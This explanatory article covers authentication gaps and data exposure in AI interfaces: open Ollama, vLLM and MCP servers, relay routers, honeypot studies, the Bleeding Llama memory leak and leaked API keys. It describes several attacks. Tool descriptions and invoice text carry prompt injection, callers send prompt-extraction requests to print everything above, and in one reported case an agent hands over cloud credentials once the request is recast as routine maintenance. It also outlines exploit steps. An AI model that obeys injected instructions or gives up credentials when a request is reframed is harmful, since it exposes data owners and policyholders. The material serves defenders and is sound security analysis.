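# Authentication and data exposure in AI interfaces

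## The interfaces, the credentials and the attackers

An AI interface is any point where a person or program sends requests to an AI system, or where an AI system sends requests to another service. Examples include the chat page of a public assistant, the programming interface (API) through which a company's software sends prompts to a model, and the connection an AI agent uses to look up a record in a database. An interface consists of endpoints, which are network addresses that each perform one function, such as listing the installed models or answering a prompt.

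An endpoint fails at authentication when it doesn't establish who is calling. It can also give a caller more than that caller should have. Exposure is what an interface lets a given attacker learn or do, whether or not anyone has done so yet. The definition includes the attacker because an interface that gives nothing to a stranger on the internet may still let the company that relays its traffic read every prompt.

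Web services had these problems long before chatbots. AI systems make them harder to solve, partly because one question may pass through half a dozen programs, some of them run by other companies, and partly because a model can act on instructions in any text it receives, whoever wrote them.

### One request from end to end

This example is invented, but its layout is common. An insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. Anyone may open the chat page and ask general questions, and policyholders who log in may also ask about their own claims.

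A policyholder asks whether the insurer has paid for a broken windscreen. The browser sends the question to the application server, the program that runs the assistant. The application server adds a system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's text), the conversation so far and a list of available tools. It sends all of this to an inference server, the software that runs the model. The insurer hosts its inference server on its own machines. A company that did not want to run a model would send the same material to a commercial provider's API.

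The model cannot query the claims database directly, so it replies with a tool call, a short structured request to run a lookup function. The application server passes the call to a tool server, which queries the database and returns the record. The application server then sends the record to the model along with everything else, and the model writes the sentence the policyholder reads.

The insurer's tool server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The application is called the host, and it contains one client for each server it connects to. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. Some tool servers run as local processes on the user's device, but the insurer's runs as a network service.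 Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a networked tool server takes on the authentication and access-control duties of any web application.

When claims surge after a storm and the inference server cannot keep up, the application server sends the overflow to a router, a service that accepts prompts through one interface and forwards them to many model hosts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router authenticates the caller, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The provider therefore receives a credential that identifies the router's account, not the insurer or the policyholder.

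### Answering prompts and managing models

An inference server usually does more than answer prompts. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, has endpoints for reporting its version, listing its models, answering prompts, and downloading, uploading, creating, copying and deleting models. These endpoints share the same network address, and Ollama requires no authentication for its local API.

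A stranger who can send prompts to the insurer's server gets free answers and slows the service for everyone else. With access to the management endpoints, the same stranger could delete the model or replace it with an altered one under the same name. Policyholders would then be talking to the altered model, on a chat page that looked the same as before. Management endpoints are riskier because a single request to one can change what every later user receives.

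Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, measured what strangers try on open Ollama servers. They built decoys that imitated Ollama with no model behind them, and left four open to the internet for 84 days from late June 2026. The decoys logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Nearly four fifths were for the version or the list of available models, and 56,063 went to the endpoints that run a model. Only 3,983 were attempts to change the models, and 3,832 of those were download requests from 45 addresses.

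That small remainder included some of the most hostile material. Attackers put cryptocurrency-mining commands in the definitions of new models and entered paths to cloud credentials and private keys in the model name field. They tried 29 times to create a model under the name of an official one, and some callers planted prompts asking for Bitcoin. More than half of the download requests named models that looked like test strings, probably to check whether the server would carry out requests. The decoy cannot show how many of the attempts would have worked on a real server.

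Setting a password or key on the server may not close the management endpoints. In vLLM, another widely used inference server, the API key option covers only addresses that begin with /v1 and a few similar prefixes. vLLM's *Security* documentation lists endpoints that stay open after the key is set, including ones that pause the server, abort requests in progress or update the model's weights, and one that answers prompts at a different path. The developers recommend a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the server and forwards only requests to endpoints the operator has explicitly listed.

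### Credentials

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides what that caller may see or do. Web servers use a separate error code for each. A tool server that follows *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), returns 401 when a credential is missing or invalid, and 403 when the credential is valid but lacks the necessary permission. Code 401 signals failed authentication, but its official label is "Unauthorized", which has confused newcomers for years. The same document makes the whole mechanism optional, so a tool server can comply with MCP without checking any caller's credentials.

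Four kinds of credential recur:

- A password is a string that a person memorises and types in to prove who they are.
- An API key is a long secret string that identifies the caller and works for anyone who holds it. It may last indefinitely: keys for Ollama's hosted service, for example, stay valid until their owner revokes them.
- An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service issues after login and limits to stated permissions. Programs often obtain one through OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one program act on their account at another service without sharing a password.
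- A session is a continuing interaction that begins with a login. The browser holds a session secret, typically in a cookie, and presents it with each request so that the user need not log in again.

Access tokens are safer than API keys mainly because they expire and permit less, but a thief can use either. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the common form, the bearer token, as one that anyone who holds it can use. MCP requires the client to send its token with every request and forbids putting it in the web address, where it could end up in server logs. The protocol's July 2026 revision also removed the need for a shared session store, so a tool server no longer has to keep a record of its callers between requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

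Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, encrypts the content of a connection and lets the browser verify that it has reached the insurer's real server. It does not normally verify who is connecting to the server. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that such channels do not require the server to authenticate the client unless someone specifies it.

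Many requests inside an AI system also involve two identities, those of the program that sends the request and the person it acts for. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) is NIST's advice on this subject. Security Boulevard's *NIST's Guidelines for API Protection* (2025) summarises the basic checks as encryption in transit, authentication and authorization of the calling software, and then authentication and authorization of the end user. If the insurer's tool server checks only the software, it can verify that the application server is calling, but it has no grounds for refusing a request for the wrong person's claim.

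The insurer's design, on paper, is as follows.

| Connection | Intended caller | Credential | What passes over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to application server | Anyone for general questions; policyholders for claims | None, or a session that starts with a password | Questions and answers |
| Application server to inference server | The application server | API key | System prompt, conversation, claim records |
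| Application server to tool server | The application server, for one logged-in policyholder | Access token | Tool calls and claim records |
| Tool server to claims database | The tool server | Database password | Queries and records |
| Application server to router | The application server | API key from the router company | The same as to the inference server |
| Router to outside model host | The router | The router company's own key | The same again |

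### Four attackers

**The stranger** has a network connection and no credential. Strangers can reach the chat page, whatever it returns before login, and any other endpoint that responds without a key. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any request to a public endpoint, set up malicious web pages and lure users to them, but who cannot break TLS or take over a user's device. They found 7,973 live tool servers on the public internet, of which 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key or token and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer system. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. If the insurer left its tool server open, a stranger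 could read claims without sending a prompt to the model.

**The account holder** has logged in and may be a paying customer. This attacker sees their own records and the assistant's replies, and can type anything into the chat. Only authorization keeps one policyholder from reading another's file. In a system shared by several companies, called tenants, authorization must also keep each tenant's data separate from the others'. An account holder can also try to get the model to repeat its system prompt or other text it has received. This takes little skill to try. Elzer and colleagues logged 138 prompts that sought earlier messages, some of which told the model to print everything above the current line. Those callers had no accounts, but that prompt works equally well for a logged-in user.

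**The observer** can see which servers are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, but cannot read the encrypted content. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives as examples a state agency at the internet service provider, someone on the local network, and someone on the same Wi-Fi router. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the content of each piece but not its approximate length. The sequence of lengths and pauses is a side channel, which leaks information through by-products such as timing and size rather than through the content of the reply. *Whisper Leak* reports using this side channel to infer the topics of prompts to 28 models. The classifier looked only for one topic chosen beforehand and did not recover the conversation, but this could still matter to an insurer's customer if the topic were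 a particular illness.

**The middleman** is a party that handles the request legitimately, such as the insurer's router or the model host behind it. TLS protects each connection separately, and the router decrypts what arrives on one before sending it out on another. Xie and colleagues note that the prompt, the response and every tool input and output are therefore readable inside the router. Any password or key pasted into the text is readable there too. The router can also alter what it carries. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such services, which it calls relays. It explains that a customer can compare answers with those of the official API, or the bill with the reported usage, but usually cannot see what the router sends onward. A router could store every conversation and still return correct answers. Not every alteration is a sign of abuse, since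 routers routinely convert formats, reuse stored replies or switch to another model with the customer's agreement.

People move between these positions. A stranger who finds the insurer's API key in a public code repository can call the inference server as if they were the application server, as long as the key works and they can reach the inference server over the network.

### The sender and the author

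A valid key shows the inference server that the application server sent the request, but the request combines text from many authors, and the model receives it all together. The insurer wrote the system prompt, the policyholder wrote the question, and whoever runs the tool server wrote the tool descriptions. The claim file contains letters from garages, doctors and other drivers.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. An MCP client fetches a description of each tool from the server and passes it to the model, which processes it as a natural-language instruction. A malicious server operator can write into that description an order to read a private file or send data elsewhere. Five of the seven clients tested did not check descriptions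 for such content before passing them to the model. The attacker does not have to steal a credential, because the user has willingly connected to the server.

In the insurer's system, a garage might help a customer in a dispute by adding a hostile line to its invoice, instructing the assistant to look up the other driver's claim and quote it in the reply. The policyholder's login and the application server's key are both genuine. If the tool server returns any claim the application server requests, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its own rights for someone who lacks them.

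NIST uses a separate term, authenticity, for the property that data came from its purported source. A digital signature on the invoice could establish that the garage wrote it, but the line would be just as harmful. A tool server that releases only the logged-in policyholder's claims, regardless of the instructions in the model's input, would stop this lookup. The policyholder's own file would still be open to misuse, since the assistant is authorized to read it.

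## Interfaces that ask for no credentials

Many AI interfaces have no login, so anyone who can reach the address gets the same service as the owner. An attacker doesn't have to depend on somebody else's valid login, as they would when hiding an instruction in an invoice.

### How a private server becomes public

Few operators intend to make an inference server public. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) attributes the exposure to a division of work in which developers write software for a trusted network and leave operators to provide that network. For example, Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines, has a control dashboard without authentication. Its design assumes that a firewall will keep outsiders away, so the dashboard is open to them if nobody sets one up.

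Ollama also requires no credentials, but by default it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, at 127.0.0.1, port 11434. An operator who wants to share the server with colleagues changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting. The examples in Ollama's documentation set it to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections at every network address the machine has. Anyone on the office network can then reach a server running on an office computer behind a firewall, and anyone on the internet can reach one running on a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall.

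Ollama doesn't authenticate callers, but outsiders can't connect to it until someone changes a setting or adds another program. Security writers often get this default wrong. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory on a serious Ollama flaw, states that the program listens on all network interfaces by default, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes its API as public by default.

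That other program may be a proxy or a tunnel. Ollama's documentation has a recipe for putting nginx, a common web server, in front of Ollama and forwarding every request without checking who sent it. It has similar recipes for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, two services that make a local program reachable from outside. Following any of these can expose a server that still binds only to 127.0.0.1, so checking the bind address is not enough. Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, can also expose Ollama. The documentation includes a command that connects a container's port 11434 to the same port on the machine, and Docker by default accepts outside connections to ports published this way.

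Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide to connecting the Drupal website software to AI models, covers opening port 11434 in the firewall and then serving Ollama at 0.0.0.0.

Users have been asking Ollama's developers for built-in authentication since October 2023. According to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, by LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for exposed systems, a contributor submitted working code for password protection in September 2024. Ollama's founder rejected it and suggested using a proxy instead, later explaining that operators have different login arrangements and that several proxy programs can handle them. LeakIX agrees that proxies work but argues that hardly anyone sets one up. Its scan can't establish that, because servers behind a proper proxy don't show up as open. LeakIX's stronger argument is that the database programs Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch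 also began by assuming they would run on trusted networks, and all three changed their defaults after attacks. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and held them for ransom.

### What an open inference server reveals

A stranger can learn a good deal about an Ollama server from ordinary requests, without exploiting any flaw.

| Ollama endpoint | What a stranger can learn or do |
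|---|---|
| / and /api/version | Confirm that the server runs Ollama, and which version |
| /api/tags | List the installed models, with their sizes and formats |
| /api/ps | See which models are in memory now |
| /api/show | Read a model's details and prompt template |
| /api/generate and /api/chat | Get answers at the owner's expense |
| /api/pull | Download another model onto the server |
| /api/push | Send a model from the server to an outside registry |
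| /api/create, /api/copy and /api/delete | Add, duplicate or remove models |

A stranger can look up the version number in public lists of security flaws. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers in its scan ran versions with a 2024 flaw that can give an outsider full control of the program's environment. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-37032 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

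The network company Cisco reviewed the least common model names on open servers and found that some were enough to work out who ran the server. The list of models also gives clues to the hardware, which could help a thief looking for free computing power choose the most powerful servers. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) sampled 254 open servers in the European Union and found 30 with models in formats that, by its account, need recent data-centre graphics processors.

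The /api/show endpoint returns a model's prompt template and may also return the operator's instructions. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, found at least 201 servers with standard system prompts that told the model to drop its safety restrictions. It also reports that 48% of servers advertised tool calling, which it treats as the most serious risk among open Ollama servers. However, a tool call does nothing until another program carries it out, and the 48% figure doesn't show how many servers had such a program attached.

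Ollama can also pass prompts to models that run in its own cloud, and these require an account. Once a server's owner has signed in, Ollama authenticates cloud requests for them, including those that arrive through the local API. A stranger who can reach that API could therefore use the owner's account without a key, at the owner's expense.

The management functions don't require credentials either. insecurestack deleted a model from its own server with one unauthenticated request. LeakIX points out that a stranger can use the push function to copy a company's privately trained model to another registry, which could give a competitor the results of months of work.

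Hou and colleagues tested these endpoints on a sample of 384 public Ollama servers. The endpoint for listing models responded in 75% of cases, chat in 57%, deletion in 28% and the version number in only 2%. They interpreted the low rates as signs that operators had partly restricted access to their servers. That seems unlikely for the version number, since an operator who wanted to protect a server would hardly hide its version and leave deletion open. How the researchers formed each request may explain more of the differences.

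Hou and colleagues found that ComfyUI, a program for generating images, can reveal the operating system, memory and graphics card of the computer it runs on. Another program, llama.cpp, which runs models, can reveal where the model files are stored on the disk.

### What a list of tools reveals

If a tool server requires no credentials, a stranger can read the same tool descriptions that it supplies to AI applications. The server may also offer resources, which are files or data the client can read. If an insurer's tool server were open, a stranger could send one request to learn that the server looks up claims, and read in the tool's description how to retrieve one.

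*MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, collected tool lists from 12,520 MCP services in April 2026. Judging by the tools' names, 1,056 services offered direct access to databases and 687 offered control of the underlying system. About 90 tools had names such as "run_command" or "shell_exec", and many of their descriptions mentioned running commands or code. One server seemed to be on a personal laptop and offered full command-line access and the ability to read and write the clipboard. Another listed functions for creating and looking up payments.

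Censys did not call any of the tools, so it doesn't know how many worked. A tool called "shell_exec" may be a dummy, or may require a personal token when someone uses it. The list is still useful to an attacker, who can search thousands of servers for promising tool names and try only the tools that match.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open MCP servers more closely and found the exposed customer system. The company had left out authentication by mistake, and the flaw is now publicly listed as CVE-2025-61510. An attacker needs no technical skill beyond connecting an MCP client, because the server provides instructions for querying the records.

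### Bleeding Llama

In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), a common programming mistake in how Ollama reads files. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Because Ollama requires no credentials, anyone who could reach a server could exploit the flaw to copy private data from its memory.

The mistake is in the code that creates a model from an uploaded file. The file, in a format called GGUF, contains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in blocks called tensors, and the file lists the size of each block. Ollama can also compress the weights while creating the model, a step known as quantization. Versions before 0.17.1 did not check the listed sizes against the data received. If a listed size was much larger than the block's contents, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever it had stored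 next in memory. It then wrote all of this into the new model as though it were weights.

An attack takes three requests. The attacker uploads the misleading file, has Ollama create a model from it, and then has Ollama push the model to a registry the attacker controls. The last request is an ordinary use of a management function, and it sends the attacker the stolen memory, which would otherwise stay in a file on the victim's disk.

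The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) says that memory can contain system prompts, other users' conversations, API keys and environment variables (settings that often include passwords). When engineers connect a coding assistant to Ollama, the output of every tool the assistant uses also passes through the server. At the insurer, that would include claim records.

Authentication would have limited the attack to people with a credential, though it would not have prevented the programming mistake. LeakIX had argued before the disclosure that as long as Ollama requires no credentials, anyone on the internet can exploit each new flaw. A firewall that blocked unexpected outgoing connections would also have stopped the third request.

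*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the corrected version to 25 February, more than two months before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May. Operators who updated promptly were safe before most people had heard of it. Updating doesn't recover data that has already leaked, so Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace the keys and passwords it held.

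There is a little evidence that attackers were interested. In the months after the disclosure, the decoy servers run by Elzer and colleagues received 121 requests to create a model and 24 to push one. One creation request contained a reference to a GGUF header overflow, which suggests that somebody was testing for this kind of flaw.

### How many servers are open

In the broadest survey, Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to look for 15 kinds of AI software. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 public services, including 155,423 for Ollama, 37,242 for Open WebUI (a chat page often used with Ollama) and 6,077 for vLLM. More than 40% of all the services were reachable over unencrypted connections.

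Most of the services that a stranger can find did not respond when the researchers sent API requests without credentials. In samples of each kind, 309 of 384 Ollama servers responded, compared with 10 of 362 for vLLM and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI. Scaling each sample up to the full count gives an estimate of about 133,000 services that would have responded, about 94% of them Ollama servers. The number of separate machines is smaller, since 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two network addresses.

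Estimates for Ollama alone range from 1,139 to about 300,000, mostly because the studies counted different things for different lengths of time. Cisco and insecurestack searched Shodan, another search engine for connected devices. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scans.

| Ollama servers | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | Cisco, September 2025 | Servers found through Shodan |
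| About 10,600 | Censys, September 2025 | One day's results, without likely decoys |
| 12,269 | LeakIX, 2026 | Servers open without authentication at the time of writing |
| Over 25,000 | insecurestack, April 2026 | Results of one Shodan search |
| 155,423 | Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | Services in FOFA's index |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS | All hosts seen over 293 days |
| About 300,000 | Cyera, May 2026 | "Exposed" servers, with no method given |

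SentinelLABS' total is cumulative, so a server that was online for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran all year, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. The total may also include the same machine several times, because home internet connections often change address. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. The project recorded 7.23 million sightings, or roughly 24,700 a day, which is close to what other scans found on a single day. Elzer and colleagues cite a similar total from Xu and colleagues, who saw 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days, while Shodan listed nearly 20,000 at the time of Elzer and colleagues' own paper.

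Hou and colleagues' figure of 155,423 is harder to explain. Four fifths of their sample responded, so records of servers that had gone offline can't account for most of it. Part of the difference may come from counting several services on one machine separately, whereas Censys counted hosts, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 exposed servers has the least support. longform.social (2026) reported that a comparison of Shodan and Censys data, six days after the advisory appeared, found between 25,000 and 30,000 exposed Ollama deployments. The larger number had already spread by then. *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, gave it as the number at risk from Bleeding Llama. Even if 300,000 servers had been exposed, those with the February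 update would not have had the flaw.

Comparing two snapshots can also mislead. insecurestack compared its count of 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139 from seven months earlier and concluded that better indexing by Shodan could not explain the 22-fold rise. But Censys counted 21,100 hosts in the same month as Cisco, before removing suspected decoys. Most of the apparent growth therefore came from Shodan recognising more hosts. The actual increase may have been about a fifth or less.

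Censys' smaller figure of 10,600 excludes every host that ran more than 45 different services at once, which is common among decoys but rare among real machines. This crude rule removed half of the total. insecurestack doesn't mention a similar filter, so its 25,000 may include many decoys. A reasonable estimate for 2025 and 2026 is 20,000 to 30,000 reachable hosts at any one time, perhaps half of them real.

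Even fewer servers answer a prompt. Cisco sent a simple test question and got replies from 214 of the 1,139 servers in its study. Censys sent two questions to every model it could see on the 10,600 servers in its own study and got replies from about 1,500. Both results probably undercount the servers that could answer. Ollama unloads an idle model after five minutes by default, and Elzer and colleagues measured a delay of nearly a minute when their test server had to switch models. A scanner that times out before the model loads will record a working server as unresponsive. Cisco reports that the servers that didn't answer had no model running, but a stranger could use the pull function to install one.

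For the same reason, insecurestack's finding that 8–12% of sampled servers had a model in memory shows only that most of the others had received no prompt in the previous few minutes, not that they were abandoned.

*Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg's study for the security company Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers by searching Shodan for ones that responded to an opening message without credentials. Goldberg checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication. The search criterion makes this result less striking than it would be for a random sample of MCP servers.

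Censys' count of 12,520 MCP services has a similar bias, since its scanner could not have read the tool lists of servers that required a login. The services were spread over 8,758 addresses, one of which hosted 177 of them. Censys had been scanning for MCP for only four days when it made this count. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services, and most of the increase probably came from the scanner finding services that were already online.

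Zhou and colleagues began with 28,715 candidates and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply to MCP's opening message. Because these include servers that went on to require credentials, theirs is the only one of the three studies that can give a rate. They found that 3,233 servers, or 40.55%, required no authentication. The 2,428 servers that use OAuth may still have flaws in the login itself. Censys' 12,520 should be compared with the 3,233 open servers. One reason Censys' count is higher is that Zhou and colleagues merged services with the same address and port, whereas 4,823 of Censys' services were reachable only by hostname, which allows many of them to share an address.

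### What strangers do with open servers

Most of the traffic to Elzer and colleagues' decoys, which they named Ollure, came from callers trying to find out what the server was and which models it had. Requests for the list of models made up 102,795 of the 290,887 total. Fewer than half of the 2,793 source addresses requested the front page, and the researchers suggest that some callers had already found the server through a search engine such as Shodan. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, and about two thirds of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys.

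Most prompts were also tests. More than 31,000 asked for simple arithmetic, such as 7 multiplied by 8, and about 1,500 asked the model to reverse a string of random letters. Such prompts show whether the address hosts a working model and roughly how good it is. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs, but callers tried 501 times to download models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse. They also sent more than 9,000 prompts to models in Ollama's cloud, which might have run on the owner's account if the server had been real.

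The exploitation attempts were rarer and more varied. One caller, using a Russian internet provider, asked the decoy to download "models" from addresses inside its own network, including one where cloud servers can obtain temporary credentials. This technique, server-side request forgery, uses a server to fetch things the attacker can't reach directly. The same caller tried to create models with instructions to send users' data elsewhere, and labelled many attempts with CVE numbers, some of which didn't exist. Another set of requests was meant to install a character named Drakonchik, which users of a real server might then have talked to. The character was an "AI with a soul" that would recruit students and researchers for a supposed research consortium.

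For eight weeks between May and July 2026, Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, a broader decoy that imitates Ollama, vLLM, an MCP server and eleven other AI services. It received its first request within hours of going online, and 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in total. About 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and nearly two thirds of all requests were for a list of models or the front page. These results match Ollure's fairly well, although both decoys also recorded visits from legitimate scanning companies.

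InferD's most serious finding came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to its imitation of LiteLLM, a program that forwards prompts to different model providers. LiteLLM can test a connection to a tool server, and the test can start a program that the caller names. The attackers used this to supply a script that would have searched the machine for cloud credentials and the keys of AI providers. The script would have returned what it found in the reply, as the description of a made-up tool, so an operator who monitored only for unusual outgoing connections would not have noticed. A second version of the script appeared three days later and covered more cloud services.

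Hammouchi and Lenzini decline to generalise from three addresses and one server. Decoys may also miss the more capable attackers. Neither Ollure nor InferD runs a model, so an attacker who asks a question that needs reasoning will soon notice and leave.

### Test servers and real ones

Much of the evidence supports the objection that most open servers are tests or hobby projects with nothing worth stealing. The servers that Zhou and colleagues selected at random were mostly demonstrations. In Censys' MCP data, 5,336 services had exactly the same tools as at least one other service, as copies of a template would. Some of the most alarming servers are probably decoys. One named "prod-corp-mcp-server" offered what looked like production settings and API keys on 18 hosts, but none of the data appeared to be genuine.

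The same random selection, however, included the exposed customer system. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many servers they examined, so readers can't tell from their study how common such cases are. With thousands of open servers, even a low rate would leave a fair number of real systems exposed.

A server without private data still has computing power and a network address that attackers can use. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time, which is reliable enough to run a spam or phishing operation. About a third of all the hosts were on telecom and residential networks, whose traffic many websites trust as human. Running prompts at a victim's expense is called LLMjacking. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* mentions one such campaign, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which Pillar Security reported.

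An outsider can't easily tell the two groups apart either. insecurestack notes that a small model on a rented German server might be a student's project or might process customer data for a regulated company. The owner may not know either, because a test server can acquire real data without anyone revisiting its settings. The company with the exposed customer records thought its server was internal. The owner can check whether the server is open by requesting its list of models or tools from outside the company's network. Moving it to an unusual port won't hide it, since more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found used a non-default port.

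## Leaked and stolen API keys

An operator can close most open servers to strangers by requiring an API key, but anyone who copies the key gets the same access as its owner.

A key reveals little about who is calling, even when nobody has stolen it. If the insurer's claims assistant, its overnight reports and a developer's experiment all use the same key, the model provider's logs show one customer. Google's older API keys have this limitation by design. They link a request to a project for billing but don't identify who is making it, as DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* explains. AI agents make the logs harder to interpret because an agent often runs with a person's key, and the provider can't see whether the person or the agent decided to send a request.

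Many keys also have no expiry date, so an old leak can be as useful to a thief as a new one. In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, the prompt-forwarding program, accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker used the key in October to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released a version of the program that stole its users' credentials. That version was online for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, many of them possibly automated. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

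### Where keys leak

A web page that calls a model provider directly has to contain the key, so every visitor receives a copy. Phone apps have the same problem, since anyone can download an app and search its code. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) cites a scan by the security company Quokka, which found Google keys in 39.5% of 250,000 apps. Such a key isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may only load a map.

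Developers also write keys into programs while testing them and then publish the code. A key deleted later remains in the earlier versions kept by Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code. In July 2026, a researcher known as Cereblab found that xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, could also upload these old keys from a private repository. Cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports that Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository with its history, including keys deleted months earlier. The uploads stopped after xAI changed a setting for all users.

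Coding assistants keep their settings in files that may include the addresses of tool servers and the keys to them. If a developer copies a whole project folder to a website, the web server may send these files to anyone who requests them by name. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host and found requests for the settings and credential files of Claude and Cursor. The requests for credential files checked whether the files existed without downloading them, which saves time when scanning many sites. The host had none of the files, so the logs don't show how often such scans succeed.

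Logs expose API keys when a program records its own settings in them. In research on exposed tool servers, the security company Wiz used one of the servers to retrieve a cloud program's logs and found API keys in them. People also paste keys into conversations, where a router can read them. An operator can plant canary keys in prompts to find out whether anyone is reading them.

Attackers can steal more keys at once from systems that store many together. Amazon's decoy servers recorded a campaign in which AI agents searched for LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, to steal the provider keys stored in them. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes only from decoys and includes few details about real victims.

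### How many AI keys leak

The largest recent count is in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials. GitGuardian scanned commits (saved changes to code) in public GitHub repositories and found 28.65 million new secrets in commits from 2025, including passwords and keys of all kinds. It counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

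The 81% increase in leaked AI-service secrets is partly due to the growth in public commits on GitHub, which rose by 43% to about 1.94 billion. The number of AI-service secrets per commit rose by roughly a quarter, while the number of secrets of all kinds per commit fell slightly.

The count doesn't cover private repositories, web pages, apps or logs. A leaked key may no longer work by the time a thief finds it, but many still work. daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* (2026) adds that, in the same research, MCP configuration files contained 24,008 of the exposed secrets, and owners had still not revoked 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022.

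GitGuardian also studied machines compromised in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of them and more than 100 on about 5%. Most of the machines were build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, so checking only developers' laptops would have missed most of them.

### Tool servers that act for any caller

A tool server needs its own credentials for the systems it connects to. An insurer's tool server, for example, holds the password to the claims database. If the server answers callers without checking who they are, a stranger can use that password without seeing it. The database receives a valid login from the usual program and returns the requested record.

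Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those had at least one server reachable from the internet. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system.

Censys collected tool lists without calling any of the tools, so it didn't test whether the servers would run them for a stranger. These results suggest that they often will, but usually without revealing anything sensitive. Wiz doesn't give the number of servers behind its percentages, so readers can't convert them into a count of companies at risk.

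One server returned the retirement-account balance of a named person. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker containing security cases and hardcoded credentials. Wiz also found many tools for changing or deleting records, but didn't call them to avoid causing damage, so some might have rejected the calls.

A few servers passed requests to an AI agent that could run commands. One agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials, then returned them when Wiz described the same action as routine maintenance. That server had no access control other than the model's refusals.

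Monitoring is unlikely to catch this kind of misuse because it causes no failed logins and the back-end system receives the same credential as usual. Wiz recommends requiring authentication before any tool runs and giving the server's own credentials as few permissions as possible. Limiting permissions still helps if authentication fails.

### Google's public keys and Gemini

Google's API keys are an unusual case because their owners published them on Google's advice. For years, Google told developers in its documentation to paste a key into the code of any web page that displayed a Google map. The key identified the project to bill. Google also said in its security checklist for Firebase, its platform for building apps, that such keys were not secrets.

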